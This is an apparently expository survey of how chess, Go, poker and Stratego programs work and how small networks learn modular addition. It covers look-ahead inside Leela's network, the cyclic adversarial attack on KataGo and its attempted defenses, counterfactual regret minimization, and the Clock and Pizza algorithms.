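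The grandmasters called some of the moves new or unnatural but could follow the reasons for them. In one position, AlphaZero advanced a pawn in front of its own king to gain space, which most players learn not to do. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero uses many of the same concepts as people but is more flexible about when each one matters. The study supports this for the concepts that passed the filters, but provides little evidence about the far larger number that failed, some of which may be harder for people to learn.

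### Look-ahead inside a policy network

Leela's policy network, playing without search, might recognize good moves by their general appearance or work out what would happen next. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested these possibilities on about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. The network was a transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could study one square at a time.

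In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should store something important on h4, although no piece goes there on the first move. Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching:

1. They ran the network on the puzzle and recorded the probability of the correct first move.
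2. They made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that spoiled the solution but hardly affected the weaker network's output. They ran the network on this altered position too.
3. They ran the original puzzle again, but at one layer they replaced the activity on a single square with the activity from the altered position.
4. They measured how much the correct move's probability fell. A large fall meant that the network needed the information on that square.

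They measured the fall in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct move. Patching the square of the player's follow-up move, h4 in the example, at the tenth layer cut the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. The most important of the other squares, excluding the square of the first move and the altered square, gave an average fall of 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%.

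They also found a single attention weight that often carried information from the follow-up move's square back to the first move's square. Setting that weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million, cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters.

The patching results are stronger evidence than a probe alone because they show that the network uses the information. But they apply to hard puzzles with one clear solution, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. They also examined only one line of play per puzzle, while a search compares several.

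In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied how a chess network handles several possible lines of play. In 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves, disturbing the follow-up square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other. Cruz also found weak traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both sides' moves. The network relied on different components in different kinds of position, including some that mattered mainly when checkmate was near. Cruz could not rule out that all this is sophisticated pattern matching rather than planning.

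A program without search may therefore still do something like search inside its network. Jenner and colleagues suggest that this could be true of the searchless transformer built by Ruoss and colleagues, which has a similar architecture, but they did not test it. If they are right, the strength of searchless programs does not show that good chess is possible without looking ahead. A network still differs from an explicit search because it does a fixed amount of computation for each position, while a search can continue until time runs out.

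### Solutions that the network finds and then discards

Look-ahead inside the network does not always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed each layer's activity in the same Leela network directly into the part that outputs moves, which showed the move the network would have played if it had stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer produced the right move but the final output was wrong.

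Patching and probing showed that look-ahead was working in these puzzles too. About 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The late layers favored safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 72% of the puzzles it had missed.

Preferring safe moves is sensible in most positions, and the final layer helped on puzzles the network solved. In the missed puzzles, Leela's full program found the right move when it had enough time to search. But the policy also guides that search, so when it assigns a sacrifice a low probability, the program explores that move less and takes longer to find it.

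### Plaskett's puzzle

A famous endgame problem shows how serious such a delay can be. Gijs van Breukelen composed it in 1970, and the English grandmaster Jim Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987. Among them, only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. In the corrected version, White can force checkmate in 15 moves but has to give up a knight while already behind in material. The sacrifice brings no visible gain until the very end.

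Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022), in *Chess AI*, gave the puzzle to Stockfish 14 and to a version of Leela from the same period. Stockfish found the checkmate after examining nearly 1.9 billion positions, while Leela had not found it after 60 million. Leela had a larger share of the search than usual, because Stockfish examined only about 32 times as many positions, compared with about a thousand times as many in a typical tournament.

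Leela spent 92% of its search on the wrong first move and 0.4% on the right one. Its policy gave the wrong move about twice the probability of the right one. Once it evaluated every move as losing, Leela also favored the one that would make the game last longest. Yet when Maharaj and colleagues played the right first move for it, Leela found the checkmate after searching 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same position. Leela's network makes its search very efficient in the right part of the tree, but can steer the search away from that part.

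Stockfish was slow for a related reason. It searches unpromising moves less deeply, and the knight sacrifice looks unpromising. But it searches every move more deeply over time, so it eventually finds the sacrifice.

Both programs have improved since. Stockfish 18 would search 1.9 billion positions in less than four seconds at the speed its team reports for the most powerful hardware. Leela's newer networks also solve more puzzles without search. Monroe and colleagues found that the Chessformer network's first choices solved 93.5% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 82.1% for an older convolutional network. A current Leela is therefore more likely to solve Plaskett's puzzle, but good results on ordinary puzzles do not guarantee success on one that nearly every grandmaster in the room failed to solve.

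### Fortresses and unfamiliar positions

Chess programs can also misjudge a fortress, a position in which one side has much less material but the other cannot break through. For example, a king and a few locked pawns may hold off a queen because the queen has no way in. A formula that counts material gives the side with the queen a large advantage, and alpha-beta search doesn't correct this because the extra material is still there at the end of each line it searches. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but the search would have to look 100 turns ahead to see that draw.

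A network that learns from game results has a better chance of recognizing a fortress, since games with fortresses end in draws, but its training must have included enough similar positions. The early NNUE networks learned to imitate search scores, so they probably tended to repeat the search's mistake. Stockfish's newer networks also learn from Leela's data. Current engines therefore probably recognize common fortresses more often but still get unusual ones wrong. This is an inference from how they work, and only systematic tests could show how often they fail.

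Unfamiliar positions cause a different problem for networks that play without search. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer to imitate Stockfish's moves, excluding positions where a player had more pieces of any type than at the start of a game. In ordinary test positions, its moves were always legal and matched Stockfish's first choice 56% of the time. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, its moves were still legal 90% of the time but matched Stockfish's first choice only 2% of the time. The network had learned fairly general rules for how the pieces move, but its ability to pick good moves did not carry over to these boards.

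It also played Fischer Random chess worse than programs that search explicitly. Leela with search is about level with Stockfish in that variant, so not all neural networks have this weakness.

### The levels at which chess systems are alike

All these programs solve the same problem, since the rules fix what counts as winning. The superhuman ones share only a broad outline. They all search and judge positions, but they divide the work between the two differently. Even without a search, Leela's policy network seems to look ahead.

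AlphaZero's network and Stockfish's old formula represent much of the same information, including material, threats and king safety. The formula has a separate term for each concept, while a probe has to combine the activity of many of the network's units to recover one. None of these experiments directly compares two networks of different designs, so they don't show whether such networks would also arrange positions similarly in their internal representations.

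## Go and poker: how many designs succeeded in each

Alpha-beta search with a handcrafted evaluation made chess programs superhuman, but Go programs with the same design were far weaker than the best human players.

### Why the chess method failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Neighboring stones of one color form a group, and the opponent captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe because the opponent would have to fill both. A stone placed in either eye would have no empty point beside it, and most rules forbid such a move unless it captures something.

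According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Go has about $10^{170}$ legal positions and roughly 250 possible moves per turn, compared with about 30 in chess. An alpha-beta search eight moves deep would have to score about 7.8 billion positions in Go, compared with 1.6 million in chess, even if it always tried the best move first. Eight moves is also a short search in Go, where a fight over a single group can last several times as long.

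Evaluation was at least as big a problem. A chess program can judge a position fairly well by counting material, but in Go every stone is worth the same. A position's value depends on which groups will survive, and that can depend on stones on the other side of the board. Programs such as GNU Go estimated how strongly each side's stones influenced the points around them. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), programs of this kind stayed at the level of a middling amateur for a long time. The chess approach did work in some other games. In 1997, Michael Buro's program Logistello beat the world champion at Othello by six games to none.

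### Monte Carlo search without deep networks

*Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) explains that Monte Carlo tree search removed the need for an evaluation function. From about 2006, Go programs judged a position by playing it out to the end many times with more or less random moves and counting the wins. A program can easily score a finished game, even if it can't score an unfinished one.

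Random playouts misjudge positions where only one reply works. Suppose a white group under attack survives only if White answers at one particular point. A good player always finds that move, but a player choosing at random among 100 points finds it 1% of the time, so the group dies in nearly every playout. Programmers reduced the problem by adding patterns that made the playouts less random. The best programs reached strong amateur level and could sometimes beat professionals who gave them a four-stone head start. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes progress as having stalled below professional strength.

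Even without deep networks, then, Monte Carlo search had overtaken alpha-beta search at Go, though not at chess.

### AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and KataGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the Monte Carlo search and added neural networks to guide it. A policy network learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved through self-play. A value network learned to predict the winner from positions in self-play games. The search evaluated each new position by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one (Brueck, *Google AI Wins Final Go Match*, 2016). A later version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0.

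AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and used neither human games nor playouts. It had a single network for both policy and value. Silver and colleagues describe its training as reinforcement learning from self-play alone. It beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. AlphaZero, the chess program, is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero.

The strongest open-source Go program is KataGo, which David Wu designed. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), he reports training it with about a fiftieth of the computation comparable programs had needed. After 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics cards, it overtook ELF OpenGo, a copy of AlphaZero that had needed thousands of cards for two weeks. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he explains two of the changes that made training more efficient. One lets the network combine information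 from the whole board in a single layer. The other corrects an imbalance in the training data, since every game contains many examples of good and bad moves but only one final result. KataGo still uses AlphaZero's basic cycle of search, self-play and retraining.

The same is true of the other top programs. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo openly follow AlphaZero's method. The designs of the commercial programs Golaxy and FineArt are secret, but *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) says they probably follow it too. Go's many superhuman programs therefore all share one design.

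In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one (권, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, 2026). Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. The result suggests how far ahead of people KataGo is, and the gap is smaller than in chess, where nobody would expect a small material handicap and a fast clock to make Stockfish lose a match, though no one has run comparable tests in the two games.

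### The cyclic attack

KataGo can also lose on even terms to opponents who are much worse at Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, which they call the adversary, for the sole purpose of beating it. Their method differed from ordinary self-play in four ways:

- The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself.
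- It learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
- Its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
- Its opponents became harder over time, starting with early versions of KataGo and ending with the latest version and more search.

The first weakness the adversary found was almost a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary could get KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a rule against early passing, then trained again.

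The new adversary found a much more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's network usually gives itself a better than 99% chance of winning for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search helps surprisingly little:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
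|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is far stronger than any human in normal play. With 10 million, it takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary's training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the adversary never learned to play Go well and loses even to amateurs.

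Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but an amateur-level player should win almost no games against either system, and the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies.

The best evidence that the weakness is general comes from Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team, who studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones, an advantage with which a professional would practically never lose. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 simulations a move. Other people have since beaten ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai in the same way.

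### Attempts to remove the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. The original adversary then almost stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further until it won 47% of games against a version of KataGo using 4,096 simulations. Tseng and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later tested three defenses more thoroughly.

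The researchers first attacked newer versions of KataGo that had trained on more cyclic positions. One adversary used a larger ring to win 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 simulations a move. Another used a new attack that gets KataGo to give away two stones where a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing a stone.

Their second defense was an arms race. They trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo easily beat the adversaries from earlier rounds but still lost 42% of its games to the last one at 65,536 simulations. A new adversary from outside the arms race beat it in 81% of games at 512 simulations, but only 4% at 4,096. Nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the ring, and Tseng and colleagues say people find them about equally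 easy to defend against.

For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a type of network designed for images, on games against itself. Every program attacked earlier had used, or probably used, a convolutional network. The transformer lost 78% of its games to an adversary that they adapted to it. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against it.

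The transformer was weaker than KataGo. It won two of three games against professionals, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that it reaches the level of top humans with 32,768 simulations per move. Their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, calls this "just shy of superhuman". They attacked it at twice that number, so it was probably close to the superhuman threshold. A much stronger transformer might resist the attack better. KataGo has since adopted transformers, and AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports fewer mistakes in complicated fights in its announcement *Transformers are here*. But the cyclic weakness could remain even if average play has improved, because KataGo was already superhuman when Wang and colleagues found it.

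### Similar training or a difficulty in the game

Amateurs learn to handle cyclic groups after a few examples, so these positions are not hard for everyone. The programs' shared mistake is therefore better evidence than most that the programs have similar internal structure.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks do not cause the vulnerability, and suspect that self-play does. A program that trains only against opponents that play like it may never learn to build such rings or judge them. All the vulnerable programs come from the AlphaZero family, which fits this explanation.

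However, one network has the weakness without having trained on self-play. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers and had learned only from human games. In the published version, the adversary succeeded against it 24% of the time, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional network, so the type of network matters. But 24% is still high for an opponent that amateurs can beat, and self-play can't be the cause.

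Large rings are rare in both human games and self-play games, and Wu's explanation in the Go Magic interview starts from this fact. Players use a rule of thumb that an eye is usually real if the opponent holds fewer than two of the four points diagonally next to it. The rule works for almost all groups but can fail for a group that loops back on itself. A network that sees mostly ordinary groups gets little training signal to learn a better rule. Wu says that adding examples by hand has corrected most of the positions KataGo used to misjudge, but that there are too many combinations to cover them all.

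So each explanation is partly right. Go has a shortcut that nearly always works, and networks pick it up from typical games. This would explain why every network so far has the weakness, whether it learned from people or from itself, but it would not mean that strong play requires the weakness. A few lines of ordinary code can trace a group around the board and detect a ring, so a strong program built that way would probably not have the problem. Nobody has built one, and because only one design has succeeded at Go, there is no independent program to compare.

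### Hidden information and Nash equilibrium

In chess and Go, both players see the whole position, but in poker each player holds cards that the other can't see. This changes what a program has to compute. A small game between Ann and Bob shows how.

Ann and Bob each put one chip in the pot. Ann gets an ace or a queen, with equal probability, and Bob always has a king. Ann can check, in which case the higher card wins the pot, or bet one more chip. If she bets, Bob can fold and lose his first chip, or call by adding another chip, in which case the higher card wins.

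Betting with an ace never costs Ann anything, so we can assume she always does. The interesting choices are how often she bluffs by betting with a queen and how often Bob calls. Bob can safely fold to every bet if Ann never bluffs, and he should always call if she always bluffs. Each player can exploit any predictable choice by the other, so both have to randomize.

If Bob calls with probability $c$, a bluff earns Ann $(1-c)-2c = 1-3c$ chips on average, while checking a queen earns her −1. The two are equal when $c = 2/3$. A similar calculation shows that calling and folding are equally good for Bob when Ann bluffs with one queen in three. With these frequencies, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Ann then wins an average of a third of a chip per hand, whatever Bob does.

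In any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy can't lose in the long run to any opponent, as long as the two swap seats regularly. That strategy may win less from weak players than one aimed at their mistakes.

The example also shows why ordinary search fails in poker. Once Ann has bet, calling and folding are worth the same to Bob at equilibrium, so a search that starts from this point gives no basis for choosing between them. But if he always folded, Ann would start betting with every queen and win one chip per hand. Bob's right decision after a bet depends on what Ann would have done with a card she may not have.

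### Counterfactual regret minimization

Most successful poker programs find approximate equilibria with counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, which researchers at the University of Alberta introduced in 2007. The program plays both sides over many rounds. After each one, it works out how much better or worse every possible action would have done than the current mix of actions, and adds the difference to a running total called regret:

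$$R_T(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\bigl(v_t(a) - v_t\bigr)$$

- $v_t(a)$ is the average winnings from choosing action $a$ at this decision in round $t$.
- $v_t$ is the average winnings from the current mix.
- $w_t$ is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to this decision. It leaves out the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had been trying to get there, which is why the method is called counterfactual.

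In the next round, each action gets a probability in proportion to its regret. Actions with negative regret get none.

Suppose that in the first round Ann bluffs half the time and Bob calls half the time. Bluffing earns Ann −0.5 on average and checking earns −1, so her mix earns −0.75. She gets a queen half the time, so her regret is $0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.125$ for bluffing and −0.125 for checking. Only bluffing has positive regret, so she always bluffs in the second round. By the same reasoning, Bob always calls.

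Now each bluff costs Ann two chips, when a check would have cost her one. Checking gains $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ in regret and reaches 0.375, while bluffing stays at 0.125. In the third round she therefore bluffs $0.125/(0.125+0.375) = 25\%$ of the time. The next rounds go like this:

| Round | Ann bluffs with a queen | Bob calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 100% |
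| 4 to 6 | 0% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 20% |
| 8 and 9 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 66% | 0% |

The two strategies keep changing in response to each other, but their averages over all the rounds approach the equilibrium of one third and two thirds. The program doesn't have to solve any equations or use examples of human play.

### Libratus and DeepStack

In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, up to five shared cards appear in stages, and players can bet any amount up to all their chips. The game has about $10^{160}$ decision points, far too many for CFR to handle one by one. Two programs solved this problem in different ways at almost the same time.

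Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Libratus at Carnegie Mellon University. It used no neural network. Before the match, a supercomputer computed a rough strategy for the whole game by running a version of CFR on a simplified game, which treated similar hands as the same and allowed only certain bet amounts. In the later betting rounds, Libratus computed a much more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand during play. When an opponent bet an unusual amount, it solved the remaining game again with that amount included. Overnight, it also improved the parts of its rough strategy that opponents' bets had shown to be too coarse.

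DeepStack, developed mainly at the University of Alberta, computed a new strategy at every decision instead of storing one for the whole game. It looked only a limited distance ahead, usually to about the end of the betting round, and used neural networks to estimate what each possible hand was worth beyond that point. The networks were trained on millions of randomly generated situations that had been solved with CFR. DeepStack could play on a single graphics card.

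| | Libratus | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Four specialists in two-player poker | 33 professionals, of whom 11 finished |
| Hands | 120,000 | 44,852 |
| Winning margin, per 100 hands | 14.7 big blinds | 49.2 big blinds |

The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. A player who folded every hand would lose 75 big blinds per 100 hands.

Libratus's win is stronger evidence of superhuman play than DeepStack's, even though DeepStack won by a larger margin. Libratus faced some of the best two-player specialists in the world for 20 days in January 2017, and they compared notes on its weaknesses. DeepStack's opponents came from poker in general, and most did not complete the requested 3,000 hands. It beat all 11 who did, though one of those wins could have been luck. Libratus is therefore clearly superhuman, while *DeepStack* (2017) calls its program "expert-level"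 in its subtitle. In 2020, Brown and other researchers at Facebook presented ReBeL, which combined search with learned values, as DeepStack had, but trained them through self-play. ReBeL beat one of the four specialists who had lost to Libratus, so learned values don't prevent superhuman play.

DeepStack also played against a program designed to find and exploit weaknesses. Several earlier poker programs had lost to this opponent about four times as fast as if they had folded every hand, but DeepStack beat it. The test was simpler than the attack on KataGo and can't rule out other weaknesses, but approximating an equilibrium is a more direct way to make a program hard to exploit than training it to beat copies of itself.

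Libratus and DeepStack share three features that two-player poker seems to require. They randomize, because a predictable player is easy to exploit. They track how likely each player is to hold each possible hand, because the value of a bet depends on those probabilities. And when they compute a new strategy mid-hand, they make sure it doesn't give the opponent more to gain from having played differently earlier, which is the mistake Bob makes if he always folds. An evaluation function for poker therefore can't assign a number to each position alone, as one for chess can. DeepStack's networks need both players' probabilities for all 1,326 possible hands as an input.

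A poker program can succeed without neural networks, as Libratus did, or without a strategy prepared for the whole game, as DeepStack did. Both programs used CFR, but it is harder to tell whether success requires it. The teams worked separately, but they had read the same papers, and CFR was the best-known method available.

### Stratego: too many possibilities to list

Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, shows that CFR isn't the only way to handle hidden information. There are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the poker methods need more computation as the number of hidden possibilities grows, so they work with 1,326 hands but not with Stratego.

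DeepMind's DeepNash dealt with this by not searching. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how it learned a policy network through self-play. Ordinary self-play can cycle among strategies in such games, as Ann and Bob do, so the training method penalized the network for moving too far from a periodically updated reference strategy. DeepNash reached an expert but not superhuman level. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it reached third place among the players on Gravon, an online games site.

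Sokota and colleagues added search in their program Ataraxos. One network learns to play, and another learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from the moves so far. Before each move, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements, tries its options on each, and adjusts its policy for that one decision. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Training cost a few thousand dollars.

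The difference between the two programs doesn't prove that search is necessary, because Ataraxos also had a better training method. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, have since used simple self-play to train a policy network that is superhuman at Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. The network beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Far fewer people study Generals.io seriously than chess or Stratego, so its best human players are probably further from perfect play.

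### Why the number of designs differs

Chess has two independent superhuman designs and Go has one. Poker has at least two, although they share more of their method than the chess designs do. Three features of the games probably explain most of these differences.

The number of designs that succeed in a game depends partly on whether people can write a usable formula for evaluating positions. In chess they could, and fast search made up for the formula's crudeness. Nobody could write one good enough for Go, so Deep Blue's design was never a serious option there, and programs had to learn how to evaluate positions. In poker, Libratus could avoid the need for such a formula by computing the rest of a hand to its end.

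The amount of hidden information also limits which designs can work. When nothing is hidden, a program can search from the current position alone. When an opponent could hold any of 1,326 hands, the program can keep track of every one. When there are $10^{33}$ possible hidden arrangements, it has to sample them or rely on a trained policy, which rules out the methods used by Libratus and DeepStack.

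How good a design must be to count as superhuman depends on how well the best humans play. People are poor at calculating long sequences of captures or exact bluffing frequencies, so several kinds of program can beat them at chess and poker. But the best Go players judge whole-board positions very well, and only one design has done better so far.

The number of successful designs also depends on which design succeeded first. Once AlphaGo had won, and especially once DeepMind had published the method, Go programmers had little reason to spend years on anything else. Chess programmers had already spent decades improving alpha-beta programs when AlphaZero appeared. If deep networks had come first in chess, perhaps nobody would have built Deep Blue.

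## Modular addition: small networks whose algorithms can be read in full

Go has only one successful design to study, and nobody has fully worked out how the networks in chess programs choose their moves. Some researchers therefore compare networks on a much easier task, adding hours on a clock. Something that starts at 8 o'clock and takes 6 hours ends at 2, because the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians write this as 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). The 12 is the modulus, and other whole numbers can take its place.

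Small neural networks can learn modular addition perfectly, so differences in skill do not complicate comparisons between them. With a modulus of 59 there are only 3,481 possible input pairs, so researchers can check them all. They can also train hundreds of networks and, with some effort, work out what each one computes. This makes the task a good test of universality, the hypothesis that separately trained networks learn the same internal features and algorithms for the same task.

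Researchers usually train a network on part of the addition table and test it on the rest. At first, the network often memorizes the training sums and gets nearly all the others wrong. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen sums rises sharply, a change known as grokking. From then on, the network must be using some general method.

### The Clock algorithm

A network starts by converting each number into a list of coordinates, which it learns during training. In many trained networks, these coordinates place the numbers around a circle. The number $t$ goes to the point

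$$(\cos wt,\ \sin wt), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{n}$$

where $n$ is the modulus and $k$ is a whole number, the frequency. With $n = 12$ and $k = 1$, each number is 30° further round than the last, as on a clock. With $k = 5$, each step is 150°.

Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer solved the task by adding angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Clock algorithm. In the example, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. They add up to 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2.

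The network has coordinates and not angles, so it needs two rules from trigonometry:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$
$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y$$

The coordinates of 8 are (−0.5, −0.87) and those of 6 are (−1, 0). The rules turn them into (0.5, 0.87), which is the point for 2. The network then gives every possible answer $c$ a score:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}(c) = \cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr)$$

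Here the answer, 2, scores 1, its neighbors 1 and 3 each score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1. The network outputs the number with the highest score.

### The Pizza algorithm

The Clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of one number by those of the other. Ordinary layers are poorly suited to this because they only add up weighted inputs and apply a simple rule to the total. A transformer's attention mechanism can do it because it multiplies information by weights that depend on the inputs. Zhong and colleagues found that networks without variable attention weights tend to use a different method, which they call the Pizza algorithm.

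It averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 7, at 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, or 60°, so the answer is again 2. The numbers 11 and 3 also add to 2. Their midpoint is at 30°, on the other side of the center, and doubling 30° also gives 60°. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the center, and the lines for different sums divide the disc like cuts through a pizza.

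A network can double an angle without multiplying, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and ordinary units can easily produce absolute values. For 8 + 6, a version of this shortcut gives about 63° instead of 60°, which is still closest to 2. The scores are approximately

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}(c) = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr)$$

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the center, which is 0.87 for 8 and 6. The second is the Clock formula. The right answer still has the highest score, but the scores are closer together.

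The method fails for 8 and 2. They are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the center, which has no direction. The first factor is zero, so all twelve answers get the same score. The same happens with 7 and 1 or 9 and 3, although these pairs have different sums.

### How other circles repair the failure

Networks get around this by adding up the scores from several circles with different frequencies. With a modulus of 59, two numbers that are 29 apart are almost opposite each other at frequency 1, so the first factor is only 0.03. At frequency 2, they are almost at the same point, so the factor is nearly 1.

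A modulus of 12 is more awkward. At frequency 2, the numbers 8 and 2 are both at 120°, so their midpoint is no longer the center. But 10 and 4 also share a point, so the usual formula gives them equal scores. Zhong and colleagues found that networks can break this tie by using a double-frequency circle differently. The network leaves the midpoint's angle unchanged and favors the answer on the opposite side of the original circle. Here, the opposite side is at 300°, the position of 10, which is the correct answer.

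This second rule works for opposite numbers but points the wrong way for numbers that are close together, so it must count for less than the first. If it counts half as much, the right answer wins for every pair, with a combined score of at least 0.5.

The network that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely had three main circles, each with a double-frequency partner. One main circle alone gave the right answer for 32.8% of sums. The three together got more than 90% right, and all six circles got every sum right.

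### Which networks learn which algorithm

Zhong and colleagues compared two kinds of one-layer transformer, one with normal attention and one with attention weights fixed at a constant value. They used two tests to tell the algorithms apart:

- In the Pizza algorithm, the right answer's score should depend on how far apart the two numbers are. In the Clock algorithm, it should not.
- The Pizza algorithm adds the two points together, so a small change to either should affect the scores in the same way. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing one depends on the other.

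The fixed-attention network behaved like a Pizza on both tests, and the network with normal attention behaved much more like a Clock. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

They then trained many networks with attention strengths between these extremes. As attention strength increased, the method the networks learned changed fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock. The change came at a higher attention strength in wider networks, probably because extra width helps the ordinary layers more than attention. Some networks near the boundary may have combined the two methods.

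Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular coordinates, and only between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these for later work.

### Group operations: one family, different members

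Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied a broader set of tasks based on groups. A group is a collection of operations in which any two combine to make another and each has an inverse that undoes it. Modular addition is one example. Another is the 120 ways of rearranging five cards, since one rearrangement followed by another is itself a rearrangement.

Mathematicians can assign a matrix to every operation in a group so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. Each group has a fixed list of basic ways to do this. For modular addition, the matrices are mostly rotations, with a different set for each frequency. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks look up the matrices for the two inputs, multiply them, and compare the product with the matrix for every possible answer. For rotations, this gives twice the Clock formula,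 so the Clock algorithm is a special case.

They trained two kinds of network on seven groups and concluded that all of them used this method. But the networks did not all use the same matrices. In 50 runs on the five-card task that differed only in their random starting points, most networks used two of the six nontrivial sets, some used more, and which sets they used varied. Networks also often used one set when another would have performed better with weights of the same total size, so efficiency alone doesn't explain which sets they used.

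Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality, in which networks share general principles, and against strong universality, in which they share the specific features too. They suggest researchers might eventually draw up something like a periodic table of features, with each network using some of them.

### Disagreement about what the networks compute

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the card experiment with the same kind of network but found almost no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices. Instead, each unit seemed to sort the rearrangements into classes, for example by which card ends up in first place. Knowing the first card leaves many possible rearrangements, but combining such facts identifies a single one.

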